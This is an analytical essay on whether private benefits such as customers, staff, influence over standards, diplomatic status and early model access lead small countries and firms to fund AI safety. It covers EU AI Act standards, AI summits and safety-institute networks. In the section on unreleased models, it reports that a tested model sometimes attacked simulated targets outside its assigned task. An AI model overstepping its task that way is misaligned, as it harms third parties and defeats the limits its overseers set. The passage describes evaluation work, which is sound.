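Anthropic's annualised revenue reportedly rose from $14 billion on 12 February 2026 to more than $30 billion on 6 April. Because the company has promoted itself as unusually careful, its growth is often cited as evidence that safety attracts customers. But it sent customers two opposite signals in those eight weeks. On 24 February, a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages dangerous capabilities, dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Three days later, it lost the Pentagon contract. Supporters of the safety premium can credit the growth to the refusal that lost Anthropic the contract, while sceptics can point out that the company grew despite dropping the pledge.

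Anthropic's models had also become more capable, particularly at programming. According to *The Inference Bottleneck*, Anthropic launched its programming tool, Claude Code, in May 2025, and the tool was earning $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. It had 54% of the market for such tools. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding tasks, nearly five times its overall share. If a reputation for safety were the main attraction, Claude should have done well across a wider range of tasks. The pattern fits a company that sells an excellent programming tool, though some businesses may also have chosen the tool because they trust Anthropic with their code.

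A fair test would compare two models of equal quality and price, one from a developer with a better safety record. Customers could easily respond to such a difference, since *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that users typically keep two or three assistants and concluded that switching is easy. Of the 14 respondents who had switched to Claude as their main assistant, 11 came from ChatGPT, but the sample is too small to establish why people switch.

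Even a proven premium for safety would not necessarily favour small developers. If safety raises every careful developer's sales by the same percentage, the benefit is proportional to size and cannot reverse the pattern that the exploitation hypothesis predicts. A small developer gains more for its size only if safety-minded customers are a limited group. It could then make most of its sales to them, while a large rival would still depend on other customers.

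### Do researchers accept lower pay to work on safety?

Employees can judge a company's safety work better than customers can, because they see what it does when a deadline approaches. A company that pretends to care about safety may therefore deceive its customers for longer than it deceives its staff. Askell and colleagues, who were at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, note that technology workers have shown they care about the social effects of what they build.

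If a researcher would accept $400,000 from an employer whose mission she shares but would want $500,000 from any other, the mission is worth $100,000 a year to that employer. This saving is a private benefit of safety work as long as she would leave, or ask for the full salary, if the work stopped. A mission may also save money by reducing turnover, since replacing an experienced researcher takes time and interrupts projects. The Decision Lab's *Ethical AI as a Market Differentiator* makes this case in advising companies to build safer models and attract talent "that wants to stay", but it does not establish how large the effect is.

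Some researchers have resigned over safety concerns. Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team that was promised a fifth of the company's computing power. He resigned in May 2024, complaining publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and joined Anthropic the same month. OpenAI's poor reputation with its own researchers helped a smaller rival to recruit. But this is only one case, and it does not show whether Anthropic paid less. To measure retention, a study would have to compare how many safety researchers and how many other staff leave each company every year.

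Salaries are also hard to interpret. A government institute may pay less than an AI company because its staff value the mission, because public pay rules require it to, or because it hires people who could not get the higher salary. Only the first would be a mission discount. The best evidence would be the offers that people turned down. A researcher who rejects $500,000 to earn $150,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute values something about the job at $350,000 or more. Even then, the attraction might be public service, job security or interesting work.

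A researcher at a fast-growing company may also accept a low salary because she expects her shares in it to become valuable, and may stay despite doubts about safety because leaving would mean giving some of them up. Low turnover at a safety-focused company could then reflect its financial prospects as much as its mission.

### Is the gain larger for small employers?

A mission discount could favour small employers because only some researchers care strongly about safety. In an invented example, 1,000 suitable researchers could each earn $500,000 elsewhere. The most committed would accept 40% less to work for a safety-focused employer, and the discount falls steadily to zero for the least committed. An employer hires the most committed people first but pays everyone the same, so the salary has to be high enough to attract the last person hired.

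| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers needed | 100 | 900 |
| Discount that the last one accepts | 36% | 4% |
| Saving per researcher | $180,000 | $20,000 |
| Total saving | $18 million | $18 million |

Both employers save $18 million, although one is nine times the size of the other. A private benefit like this can reverse the prediction because it does not grow with the contributor's size. The two savings are equal only because of the numbers chosen, and an employer with 500 researchers would save $50 million. But the saving per researcher always falls as an employer grows, because the employer has to hire people who care less about the mission. If employers could instead pay each person the least they would accept, the average discount would be 38% for the small employer and 22% for the large one. The small employer would still save more per researcher, but by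 a much smaller margin.

The example leaves out competition between the two employers. If both wanted the same committed researchers, they would bid up salaries and lose part of the discount. A large company could also set up a safety team of 100 with its own leadership and mission, and offer it more computing power and better models to study than a small employer can. Researchers who care more about the team's work than about the parent company's record might then accept a similar discount, unless they doubted that the company would keep its promises to the team.

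The discount also has to be large relative to the cost of the safety work. If the small employer spends an extra $50 million a year on safety and saves $18 million on salaries, the savings cover 36% of the extra cost. Gains from customers, other private gains and the public benefit would have to justify the rest.

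## Does contributing bring influence over technical standards?

A technical standard is a published document that sets out an agreed way of doing something, such as testing a product or managing its risks. When a law relies on a standard, the people who wrote the standard have shaped the rules for everyone else. A country or company that works on AI safety may gain this influence because it can offer methods and experts that standards committees need.

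### Who writes AI standards?

SC 42 is the AI committee of ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was developing another 48, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. JTC 21 is the AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. It writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act.

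Each country has one representative in SC 42, usually its national standards body. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) counts 39 participating members and 26 observers. Under the ISO rules that Metanorma reproduces, ordinary committee decisions need a simple majority of the participating members that vote, and abstentions don't count. Luxembourg's vote therefore has the same weight as that of the United States. If 15 of the 39 members abstain, 13 votes are enough to pass a decision.

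Experts draft the texts in working groups. A convenor leads each group and judges when it has reached a consensus, while an editor is responsible for the wording of a particular document. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) backed a Korean expert as editor of a proposed template for recording the ethical implications of an AI application. Germany and the UK objected, but the proposal went to a ballot.

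In JTC 21, too, experts draft and national delegations vote, although ISO's rule of equal votes doesn't necessarily apply there. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment, but they have no vote. European Commission officials attend meetings and advise on the law but don't draft standards, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman in 2026. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) points out that JTC 21 holds a public enquiry before it completes a standard, and that any stakeholder from a member country can comment.

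### Why might a small country do well?

Influence over drafting is a better candidate for a private benefit of safety work than a vote is, because it depends on what a member contributes. Participating members of SC 42 have equal votes, however little they spend on safety. By 2024 they included every country with an AI safety institute, but also many countries without one.

Few people have the time to draft standards. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that, according to an official on one national AI committee, about twenty people follow the work and at most five write. In *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport appeals for more experts to join the JTC 21 working group he convenes. JTC 21's secretariat told EU governments that many of the committee's experts were new to drafting standards, in slides published by the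 Council of the EU as *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). One well-prepared expert with a tested method could therefore greatly influence a standard's text. A safety institute may have such experts, but it can only advise its national standards body or ask it to nominate them.

The cost of taking part also depends little on a country's size. Suppose one expert costs €200,000 a year and wins changes that save each affected company at home €10,000. A country with 100 such companies gains €1 million, and a country with 1,000 gains €10 million, so both should send an expert. If a second expert would add little, both countries stop at one, and the small country bears ten times the large one's burden per company.

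The private benefit in this example is proportional to size, and in the earlier model such a benefit could not reverse the burdens. But actors in that model could choose any amount of effort and always gained something from more of it, whereas a committee seat is closer to all or nothing.

Membership figures are consistent with this. Luxembourg has 28 national delegates for AI standards, or about 40 per million inhabitants. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 52 members on the Dutch committee (about 3 per million) and 89 on the British one (about 1.3 per million). However, these figures don't measure hours worked, and some of Luxembourg's delegates may represent the local offices of foreign companies.

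### What does a contributor gain?

Much of the benefit of a standard goes to companies that had no part in writing it. Under the AI Act, a "harmonised" standard is one that the Commission has requested, reviewed and cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a company's high-risk AI system, such as hiring software, follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that the system meets the corresponding requirements. A Slovenian company can rely on this presumption even if Slovenia sent nobody to JTC 21. People affected by the system may also benefit if the standard makes it safer.

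Contributors can gain more if the standard resembles what their companies already do, because those companies then have less to change. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in the European work, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts with an open call for contributions, so those who already have an internal policy can submit it and "set the frame".

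Participants also learn early what the rules are likely to require. CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents from outsiders, and Luxembourg's data sheet offers members "privileged access" to the work. This advantage shrinks once a draft goes out for public enquiry. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced that the first enquiry was weeks away. Under the original timetable, outsiders would have had less than a year to prepare before the high-risk duties began in August 2026. Because the EU has postponed those duties, they now have about two years, which makes early knowledge less useful.

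A country may also hope to create work for its testing companies, since a company that helped write a test may be the first to sell it. Corporate Europe Observatory identified two representatives of DEKRA, a German testing and certification company, among the members of JTC 21. But the AI Act lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own products, which limits the demand for outside testers.

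### Did Singapore's AI Verify influence other countries' rules?

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) developed AI Verify, a testing framework and set of software tools that helps companies check how responsibly they use AI. It would be a good example of a small country turning safety work into influence if foreign standards had adopted parts of it.

In October 2023, IMDA and the American standards agency NIST published a "crosswalk", a table that matches parts of AI Verify to parts of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. For example, under the framework, organisations should have policies for managing AI risks, and NIST (2023) matches this to AI Verify's sections on transparency, safety, fairness and several other subjects. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, and NIST (2025) matches it to the agency's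 guidance on generative AI.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* describes how these tables help a company that has adopted one framework use it to meet the criteria of the other. ZDNET's *Singapore and US sync up on AI governance* reports that this should reduce the cost of complying with both. Singaporean companies can benefit when they sell to American customers, but so can American companies that sell in Singapore.

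The tables are not evidence that Singapore changed anyone else's rules, because each one matches AI Verify to a text that already existed. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* also lists comparisons with the OECD's recommendation on AI, the proposed EU AI Act and an ISO/IEC risk management standard, all from January 2023, nine months before Singapore's. In its announcement, IMDA claimed only that the two frameworks "are aligned" (IMDA, 2023).

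Singapore is a participating member of SC 42, so it may have influenced ISO/IEC 42001 during the drafting. Proving this would require finding a Singaporean proposal whose wording or method ended up in the final text. The crosswalks show only alignment, which a small country can achieve by adapting to rules others wrote.

### How far did a first mover get in Europe?

ISO/IEC 42001 better shows how a contribution becomes a rule, although the contributor was a very large company. Marta Janczarski of Microsoft edited the standard in SC 42 and was also the JTC 21 editor for the same subject. JTC 21 needed a standard for quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. An expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 to be used for this purpose. Companies that already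 followed it would then have had little left to do.

They did not succeed. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, objected that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the AI Act deals with products. The Commission also ruled the standard unsuitable, partly because "risk" in the standard means risk to the organisation, while in the Act it means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

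JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line, keeping what it could and departing from it where the AI Act required. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. CEN and CENELEC adopted the resulting standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

Microsoft's early work thus helped set the starting point but did not decide the outcome. The wider pattern is similar. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC ones. Corporate representatives had edited six of the seven ISO/IEC standards for which it could identify an editor. This suggests that first movers gain a real advantage, but the evidence, which consists of interviews and document comparisons, does not show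 how much money a first mover saves or whether a small country could do as well as Microsoft.

### Can large companies simply send more people?

Each country has one vote in SC 42, but a company with offices in ten countries can join ten national committees. One expert recalled hearing very similar views from people from seven countries, then learning that they all had the same line manager. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations to JTC 21, including Ireland's. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee has agreed, but can influence how the committee reaches it. A small country's seat may therefore increase a large company's influence more than the country's.

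Companies hold many of the senior posts in SC 42 as well. In early 2025 its chair was a vice president in Huawei's research arm, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that reliance on ISO/IEC texts may further reduce the influence of weaker European actors, since experts from all over the world write those texts.

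Whether industry also dominates JTC 21 depends on who counts as industry. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 participants, mostly through LinkedIn, and classed 54 as company representatives and 24 as consultants, together 55%. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half. Both could be right if some consultants described themselves as independent. Without consultants, the campaign group's figure for industry falls to 38%. Neither source covers every participant, and a head count is weak evidence of who writes the standards.

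Small organisations can hold important posts too. Small Business Standards, one of the four groups the EU funds, convenes the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. Denmark's national standards body runs JTC 21's secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022). But convenors and secretaries are supposed to be neutral, so these posts may bring more information and prestige than control.

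Governments with large markets also have influence because they control access to them. A company that wants to sell AI systems in the EU has to follow EU law, whether or not the Commission drafts any standards, and the United States and China likewise require companies to follow their rules. The Commission could reject ISO/IEC 42001 because access to the European market was at stake. This limits the influence a small contributor can gain, since a government with a large market can reject the resulting standard. Such governments also have less reason to contribute, because they would have much of their influence anyway.

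### Where do the AI Act's standards stand?

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one. In October 2025 they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025), they also decided to publish standards without a final vote if the public enquiry vote was positive. In that case, the committee will address the enquiry comments only in the next version. These shortcuts favour members who joined early, because latecomers have fewer chances to change the text.

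The EU then postponed the duties, partly because the standards were late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products regulated by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2028. By 21 October 2026, only EN 18286 had become a harmonised standard, according to *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, since updated).

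The table shows how far four of the standards had progressed. The dates for the last three come from CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18282* and *prEN 18229-1*.

| Subject | Latest known stage | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 | July 2026 |
| Risk management | Sent to public enquiry in May 2026 | No date given |
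| Cybersecurity | Sent to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 | Listed for January 2027 |
| Logging | Sent to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 | Listed for May 2027 |

None of these standards is designed for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models, and it points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. Safety institutes do much of their work on these models, so the countries that fund the institutes have so far had little chance to turn that work into European standards. If the Commission does request standards, those countries will already have tests and experienced staff to offer.

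## Does contributing bring diplomatic status and access to frontier models?

A government that does safety work well could also benefit outside the standards committees. It may gain status among other governments, and AI companies may give its experts access to new models before the public gets them.

### Why would a small state want status?

Wohlforth, de Carvalho and colleagues (2017) argue in *Moral authority and status in International Relations* that small states worry about status more than established great powers do, because other governments can easily overlook a small state but notice a great power whatever it does. Small states have few other sources of power, so seeking status "may well be the only game in town".

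A small state has two audiences to impress, its peers and the great powers. Norway compares itself with other fairly small, rich democracies such as Sweden and Switzerland, so it gains little by sending more peacekeepers than Fiji. The great powers may come to see a small state as a useful ally, an impartial arbiter or a contributor to international order.

Wohlforth and colleagues draw on social psychology to describe three strategies states can use to gain status. A state can imitate higher-status states, try to beat them at what others admire them for, or win admiration for something else it does well. Few small countries could build a leading AI model, but a small country might become known for testing models well.

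Status is partly rival, meaning that one state's gain can leave less for others. MacDonald and Parent, in *The Status of Status in World Politics*, find that the usual definition conflates standing with membership. Standing is a rank, so one state can rise only if another falls. Many states can share membership of a club, though it may bring each of them less status as the club grows. Hosting an AI summit is closer to standing, because each summit has only one or two hosts.

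The economist Gordon Tullock's model of contests shows how a rival prize could affect burdens. Suppose two countries compete to host a summit by spending money on AI safety, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending. A country that values the prize at *V* and spends *x* against its rival's *y* can expect a net gain of

*Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

A country stops spending when another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, that is, when *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1, where *V* is the prize's value to that country, *x* is its own spending and *y* is the other country's. If both countries value the prize at $40 million, each spends $10 million. If one country is ten times the size of the other, the small one carries ten times the burden relative to its size. If the prize is worth $40 million to the large country and $4 million to the small one, they spend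 about $3.3 million and $0.33 million, and their burdens are equal.

A rival prize can therefore reverse the prediction if its value does not grow in proportion to size. Even the loser of the contest contributes. But the contest makes nobody safer if governments compete for the prize by offering conference halls and diplomatic favours instead of safety work.

### Do states that seek status get it?

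Some of the best evidence comes from mediation between countries in conflict. Philip Baxter, Jenna Jordan and Lawrence Rubin analysed networks of relations between states to see whether mediating helps small states such as Qatar. According to the abstract in Georgia Tech's *Baxter Co-Authors Article with Jordan and Rubin* (2018), a state that mediates more can become more central in these networks and rise in rank among its peers.

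This return has been measured, but centrality can overstate status. Mediation brings a government into contact with others, so its centrality might rise even if they thought no better of it. Governments may also choose mediators that are already well connected.

A study by the political scientist Sabrina Arias, described by Lehigh University, gives better evidence of cause and effect. When an experienced United Nations ambassador died unexpectedly in office and a novice took over, the country became measurably less active in setting the UN's agenda. A sudden death is unlikely to result from a change in the country's policy, so the loss of experience probably caused the decline. But the study measures diplomatic skill rather than status. A small state that wants influence over AI might do better to keep a few experienced people in post than to pursue a reputation.

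Other research suggests that status is hard to gain. A review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, summarises a book in which Marina Duque maps diplomatic ties between states. She finds that demanding efforts to win recognition, such as developing nuclear weapons or adopting Western-inspired human rights conventions, rarely raise a state's status. Closeness to the core Western countries and their values matters more. If that also holds for AI, a safety institute would do little for the status of a government that lacks such closeness.

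It is also hard to know whether a government was seeking status. Beaumont (2025) observes in *Rational Illusions* that researchers usually infer this motive when they can't find a convincing material one. When a country buys an aircraft carrier and leaves it to rust, prestige is a reasonable guess. The method works less well for policies with ordinary explanations. A government might found an AI safety institute because it fears AI, needs advice on regulation or hopes to attract companies. If researchers attribute to status whatever these motives don't explain, the status explanation can fit any contribution after the fact but can't predict one. The NATO studies that infer private benefits from spending patterns have the same weakness.

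Beaumont suggests studying what governments claim about their status, and to whom. In the 2000s, the British government called itself a leader of nuclear disarmament while acquiring a new nuclear weapons system. The claim won little recognition abroad, but it helped make the weapons acceptable to those of the government's supporters who opposed them. Claims about AI may serve a similar purpose. In the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promises that Britain will "lead from the front". Voters' approval is also a private benefit, but it differs from diplomatic status because every government can tell its own voters that it leads the world.

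### What did the summit hosts gain?

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) names Switzerland as the next host and the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028. The table compares the hosts with the members of the international network of AI safety institutes, through which governments share methods for testing AI.

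| Year | Host | Title | Is the host in the institute network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Yes |
| 2024 | South Korea and United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Yes, both |
| 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | France yes, India no |
| 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | No |
| 2027 | Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit | No |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | – | No |

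A country evidently doesn't need to belong to the network to host a summit. The first four hosts all have large economies, so no small state has yet gained status by hosting.

Hosts did gain some control over the agenda. At the British summit at Bletchley Park, governments agreed a declaration that emphasised risks from the most advanced models and asked for the scientific assessment that became the *International AI Safety Report*. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, still cites that mandate. It opens with forewords by a British and an Indian minister, and the Indian minister uses his country's position as the next summit host to connect safety with inclusion and fair access to computing power. But the report's independent writers had full discretion over its content, and later hosts gave their summits different themes, so a host's influence may last only until the next summit.

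A summit is also an occasion for announcing investments. Just before the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. Although the announcement followed the decision to host, it is unclear how much of the money would have gone elsewhere without a summit, because governments and companies like to save good news for such occasions, and investors in data centres also care about land, electricity and customers. The investment was not a reward for safety work, since a country can attract data centres without testing any models.

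Switzerland's motives are easier to identify because a minister stated one openly. At the Paris summit, Albert Rösti said that hosting would help "to position Switzerland with its universities and companies", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*. Switzerland also hopes to shape the international debate, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will direct the summit, which will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027.

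The Geneva AI Summit will cost the Swiss government little. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts its spending at nearly 6 million francs, or about 65 centimes per Swiss resident. Sponsors may cover part of the cost, but the government promises in a press release carried by Berufsbildung Schweiz that their money will not influence the summit's strategic direction. Small NATO allies could similarly gain prestige at low cost through infrastructure.

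Only part of this spending could count as a contribution to AI safety, because trustworthy and safe use is one of the summit's two priorities and prosperity through AI is the other. Smaller forms of recognition cost even less. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Chile, Nigeria and Rwanda, nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report*, and most of the countries had never hosted a summit.

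### Is a seat in the institute network valuable?

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

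Members can share their ideas with the other members. At a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the network presented its first guidance for independent organisations that test AI models. Three institutes also published papers of their own. Singapore's covers how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it, Canada's covers what testers should disclose, and France's covers what to test first when time and money are short.

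These papers are a fairly direct result of contributing, because a government without experienced testers would struggle to write them. But nobody has yet measured whether other institutes changed their methods in response. The UK took on a more prominent role as the network's coordinator in December 2025. Its large institute makes it a natural choice, but so do its close ties with most of the other members.

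Membership may reflect alliances as much as contributions. Most members were already allies or close partners of the United States, as one would expect from Duque's findings. No member left between December 2025 and July 2026, so a seat is probably worth at least the little it takes to keep it. No country joined in that period either, but this is harder to interpret, because other countries may not have wanted to join or the existing members may not have wanted them.

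Countries can now become founding members of an AI organization elsewhere. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. In Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026), Ethiopia's technology ministry presents the country's membership as a sign of its growing commitment to AI and international cooperation. Wohlforth and colleagues note that great powers rely on smaller states to acknowledge their greatness, which gives competing great powers a reason to offer small states membership. A small state can then gain recognition by choosing which agreement to sign, so it has less need to earn it by spending on safety.

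### What does a government learn from an unreleased model?

Access to unreleased models is a more concrete benefit than status. In 2026, the UK's AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Users of a released model see only what the developer's safeguards let through. AISI tested a version of Astra without OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks, so it could learn what the model itself was able and inclined to do. Outsiders can't repeat this test because the public version refuses advanced requests related to cyberattacks. The results matter to a government because criminals might get around the filters, or a hostile state might steal the model.

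AISI also learned how Astra behaved before the public did. OpenAI began to release the model on 3 September, and AISI reported its results on 28 September. According to The Next Web, Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets outside its assigned task, more often than an earlier OpenAI model did. If AISI had finished its tests before the release, the British government knew this at least 25 days earlier than the public. It could use such a period to warn banks and hospitals or strengthen its own networks.

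AISI may never publish some of what it learns. The Canadian institute's paper argues for being as transparent as possible about a test's purpose and method, but for withholding material that could help an attacker, including test questions about biological or chemical weapons and successful ways of bypassing safeguards. Secrecy also keeps the questions out of developers' training data, where they would make later scores misleading.

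One test can therefore yield both kinds of benefit in the joint-product model. If a developer fixes a weakness that AISI found, the benefit is public, because everyone an attacker might have harmed through it is safer. The early warning and the unpublished details help only Britain and the governments it chooses to tell. This second benefit is excludable because the developer controls who can use the model before release, and AISI controls who sees the results. It may also be slightly rival, since every additional tester takes up the developer's time and increases the risk of a leak.

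### Do contributions cause developers to grant access?

AISI's expertise gives developers a good reason to cooperate. Specialists test their models for free, and developers can tell customers and regulators that a government has tested them. An institute that had never built tests would have less to offer.

But the UK has other advantages, including its security agencies and Google DeepMind's base in London. The American institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and its successor has about a seventh of AISI's budget. Developers have reasons to cooperate with their home government regardless of how much it spends on safety.

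Membership of the network does not seem to bring the same access. In one joint exercise, the network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone can download. Its members wrote 6,000 translated prompts across ten languages, ran more than 130,000 prompts about cybersecurity, and set 40 multi-step cybersecurity tasks. Members gained experience and tests in their own languages, but not early access to a new model.

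Access also suits small states less well than status does. Suppose a team that can test frontier models costs £20 million a year, and its early warnings prevent losses of £10 for every £1 million of GDP. A country with a GDP of £3 trillion would gain £30 million, so it should pay for a team, but a country with a tenth of that GDP would gain only £3 million. The smaller country would do better to ask a larger ally for the results, which is ordinary free riding. A small state with an unusually large financial sector might be an exception, because it has more to protect than its GDP suggests.

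### How secure is access?

AISI needs developers' consent to test their unreleased models, because no British law obliges them to hand the models over. A developer can withdraw that consent quickly. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations for several weeks in 2026 for safety reasons, though the halt may not have affected AISI. Another developer could do the same because it disliked a tester's findings. Governments therefore have a reason to keep their tests useful, but also to avoid embarrassing the companies they test.

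A legal right to access is more secure. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and fine developers that refuse. However, as with standards, this power comes from the size of the EU's market, so it gives the EU no private reason to contribute. A small country could pass a similar law, but a developer might respond by not selling its model there.

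A government can therefore earn access that a company may later withdraw, or it can require access if its market is large enough. A small state outside the EU can realistically only earn access, and it has to keep paying for the staff and tests that make its institute worth inviting.

### What if governments lose interest in safety?

Status depends on what other governments admire, which can change. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Later that year, the Trump administration renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The international network dropped "safety" from its name in December. The American standards agency has since removed the word from the name of its AI consortium, which had about 280 members, as FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports.

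The names changed more than the work did. NIST's consortium still has groups on risks and on chemical and biological security, and the UK plans to increase AISI's budget. The United States also remains in the network, and NIST announced the network's agreed testing practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. "Security" may be a more accurate name for an institute that studies cyberattacks and weapons.

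The name matters for status, though. A small state that set up an institute in 2024 to join an admired group of "safety" institutes saw a year later that the leading members no longer wanted "safety" in their names. Its tests were as useful as before, but other governments may have given it less credit for them. Access depends less on the name, because a government that cares only about national security still wants to know what a new model can do.

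Talks between the United States and China in September 2026 could raise the value of safety work again. Axios reported that after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the American government announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. If the two largest AI powers take accidents seriously, other governments may pay more attention to countries with expertise in preventing them.

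But other states can't take part in a dialogue between two great powers. A small state could still contribute by developing tests that both sides trust or by offering neutral ground. Wohlforth and colleagues describe third-party roles as a Swiss speciality, so the Geneva summit is a good place to try this, if both powers attend and are willing to discuss the same dangers.

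## Which private benefits are large enough to reverse the prediction?

A private benefit can make a small actor carry the heavier burden only if it is worth more to that actor, relative to its size, than to a large one. Customers, staff, influence over standards, status and access to models differ in this respect and in how much an actor has to contribute to get them.

### How much does a small actor have to gain?

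Suppose one country has ten times the GDP of another. If each were alone and cared only about the public benefit, the large country would spend $100 million a year on AI safety and the small one $10 million. By the reversal condition, a private benefit that only the small country gets has to be enough on its own to justify about $8.2 million of spending. If both countries get the same private benefit, it has to justify about $9.1 million of spending by each.

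Real governments may spend far less than this. The American government's AI centre costs 37 cents for every $1 million of GDP. A country with a GDP of $300 billion could match that rate with $111,000 a year, which would hardly pay for one researcher. Matching the British government's rate would cost the same country $6 million a year. The United States as a whole might reach the British rate if its companies' spending counted.

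Almost any private benefit could therefore reverse the burdens of the two governments, but reversing the burdens of each country as a whole might take a benefit worth millions of dollars a year.

### What have researchers measured?

Nobody appears to have published a joint-product model of AI safety, or an estimate of what any of the five benefits is worth to a contributor. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) points out that whether careful developers become less competitive depends on how safety affects consumers' behaviour. That effect is still unknown. In a 2024 survey described in PwC's *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI*, American executives said their top reason for forgoing responsible-AI measures was that they couldn't quantify the effects.

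Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. That loss gives a company a private reason to avoid failures, but the study does not show what the company would gain from research that also protects other people.

None of the nearest formal models lets firms of different sizes choose how much to spend on reducing catastrophic risk, which is the choice that matters most here. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), laboratories choose how fast to race, but the share of their computing power that goes to safety is fixed. If they could choose it, they would move the computing power that serves customers into safety, because they gain nothing from serving customers in that version of the model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety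 improves at a constant rate whatever the two firms do. Tsoy lets firms choose how much to spend on safety, but all of his firms are the same size, and he leaves out catastrophic risks.

The table below therefore ranks the benefits by judgement, starting with the one that seems most likely to reverse burdens. "Measured" means somebody has counted or directly observed the effect in AI. "Inferred" means the effect is expected, based on how the benefit works or on evidence from other fields.

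| Private benefit | What does the next unit of contribution add? | Does the gain grow with size? | Can non-contributors be excluded? | How long does it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over standards | Much for the first expert, less for the next (inferred) | The seat does not, but the savings do (inferred) | From drafting, but not from using the standard (inferred) | Until a revision, or until a large market rejects the standard (inferred) |
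| Diplomatic status | Unknown | Hardly (inferred) | Partly (inferred) | Until governments admire something else (inferred) |
| Staff | Unknown | Less than in proportion (inferred) | Mostly (inferred) | While staff trust the employer (inferred) |
| Customers | Unknown | Yes, with sales (inferred) | Partly, since an industry shares some of its reputation (inferred) | At least a few weeks, in one case (measured) |
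| Access to unreleased models | Little until a team can test them (inferred) | Yes, with what a country has to protect (inferred) | Yes (measured) | As long as the developer consents (inferred) |

### Does a gain that grows with sales favour large firms?

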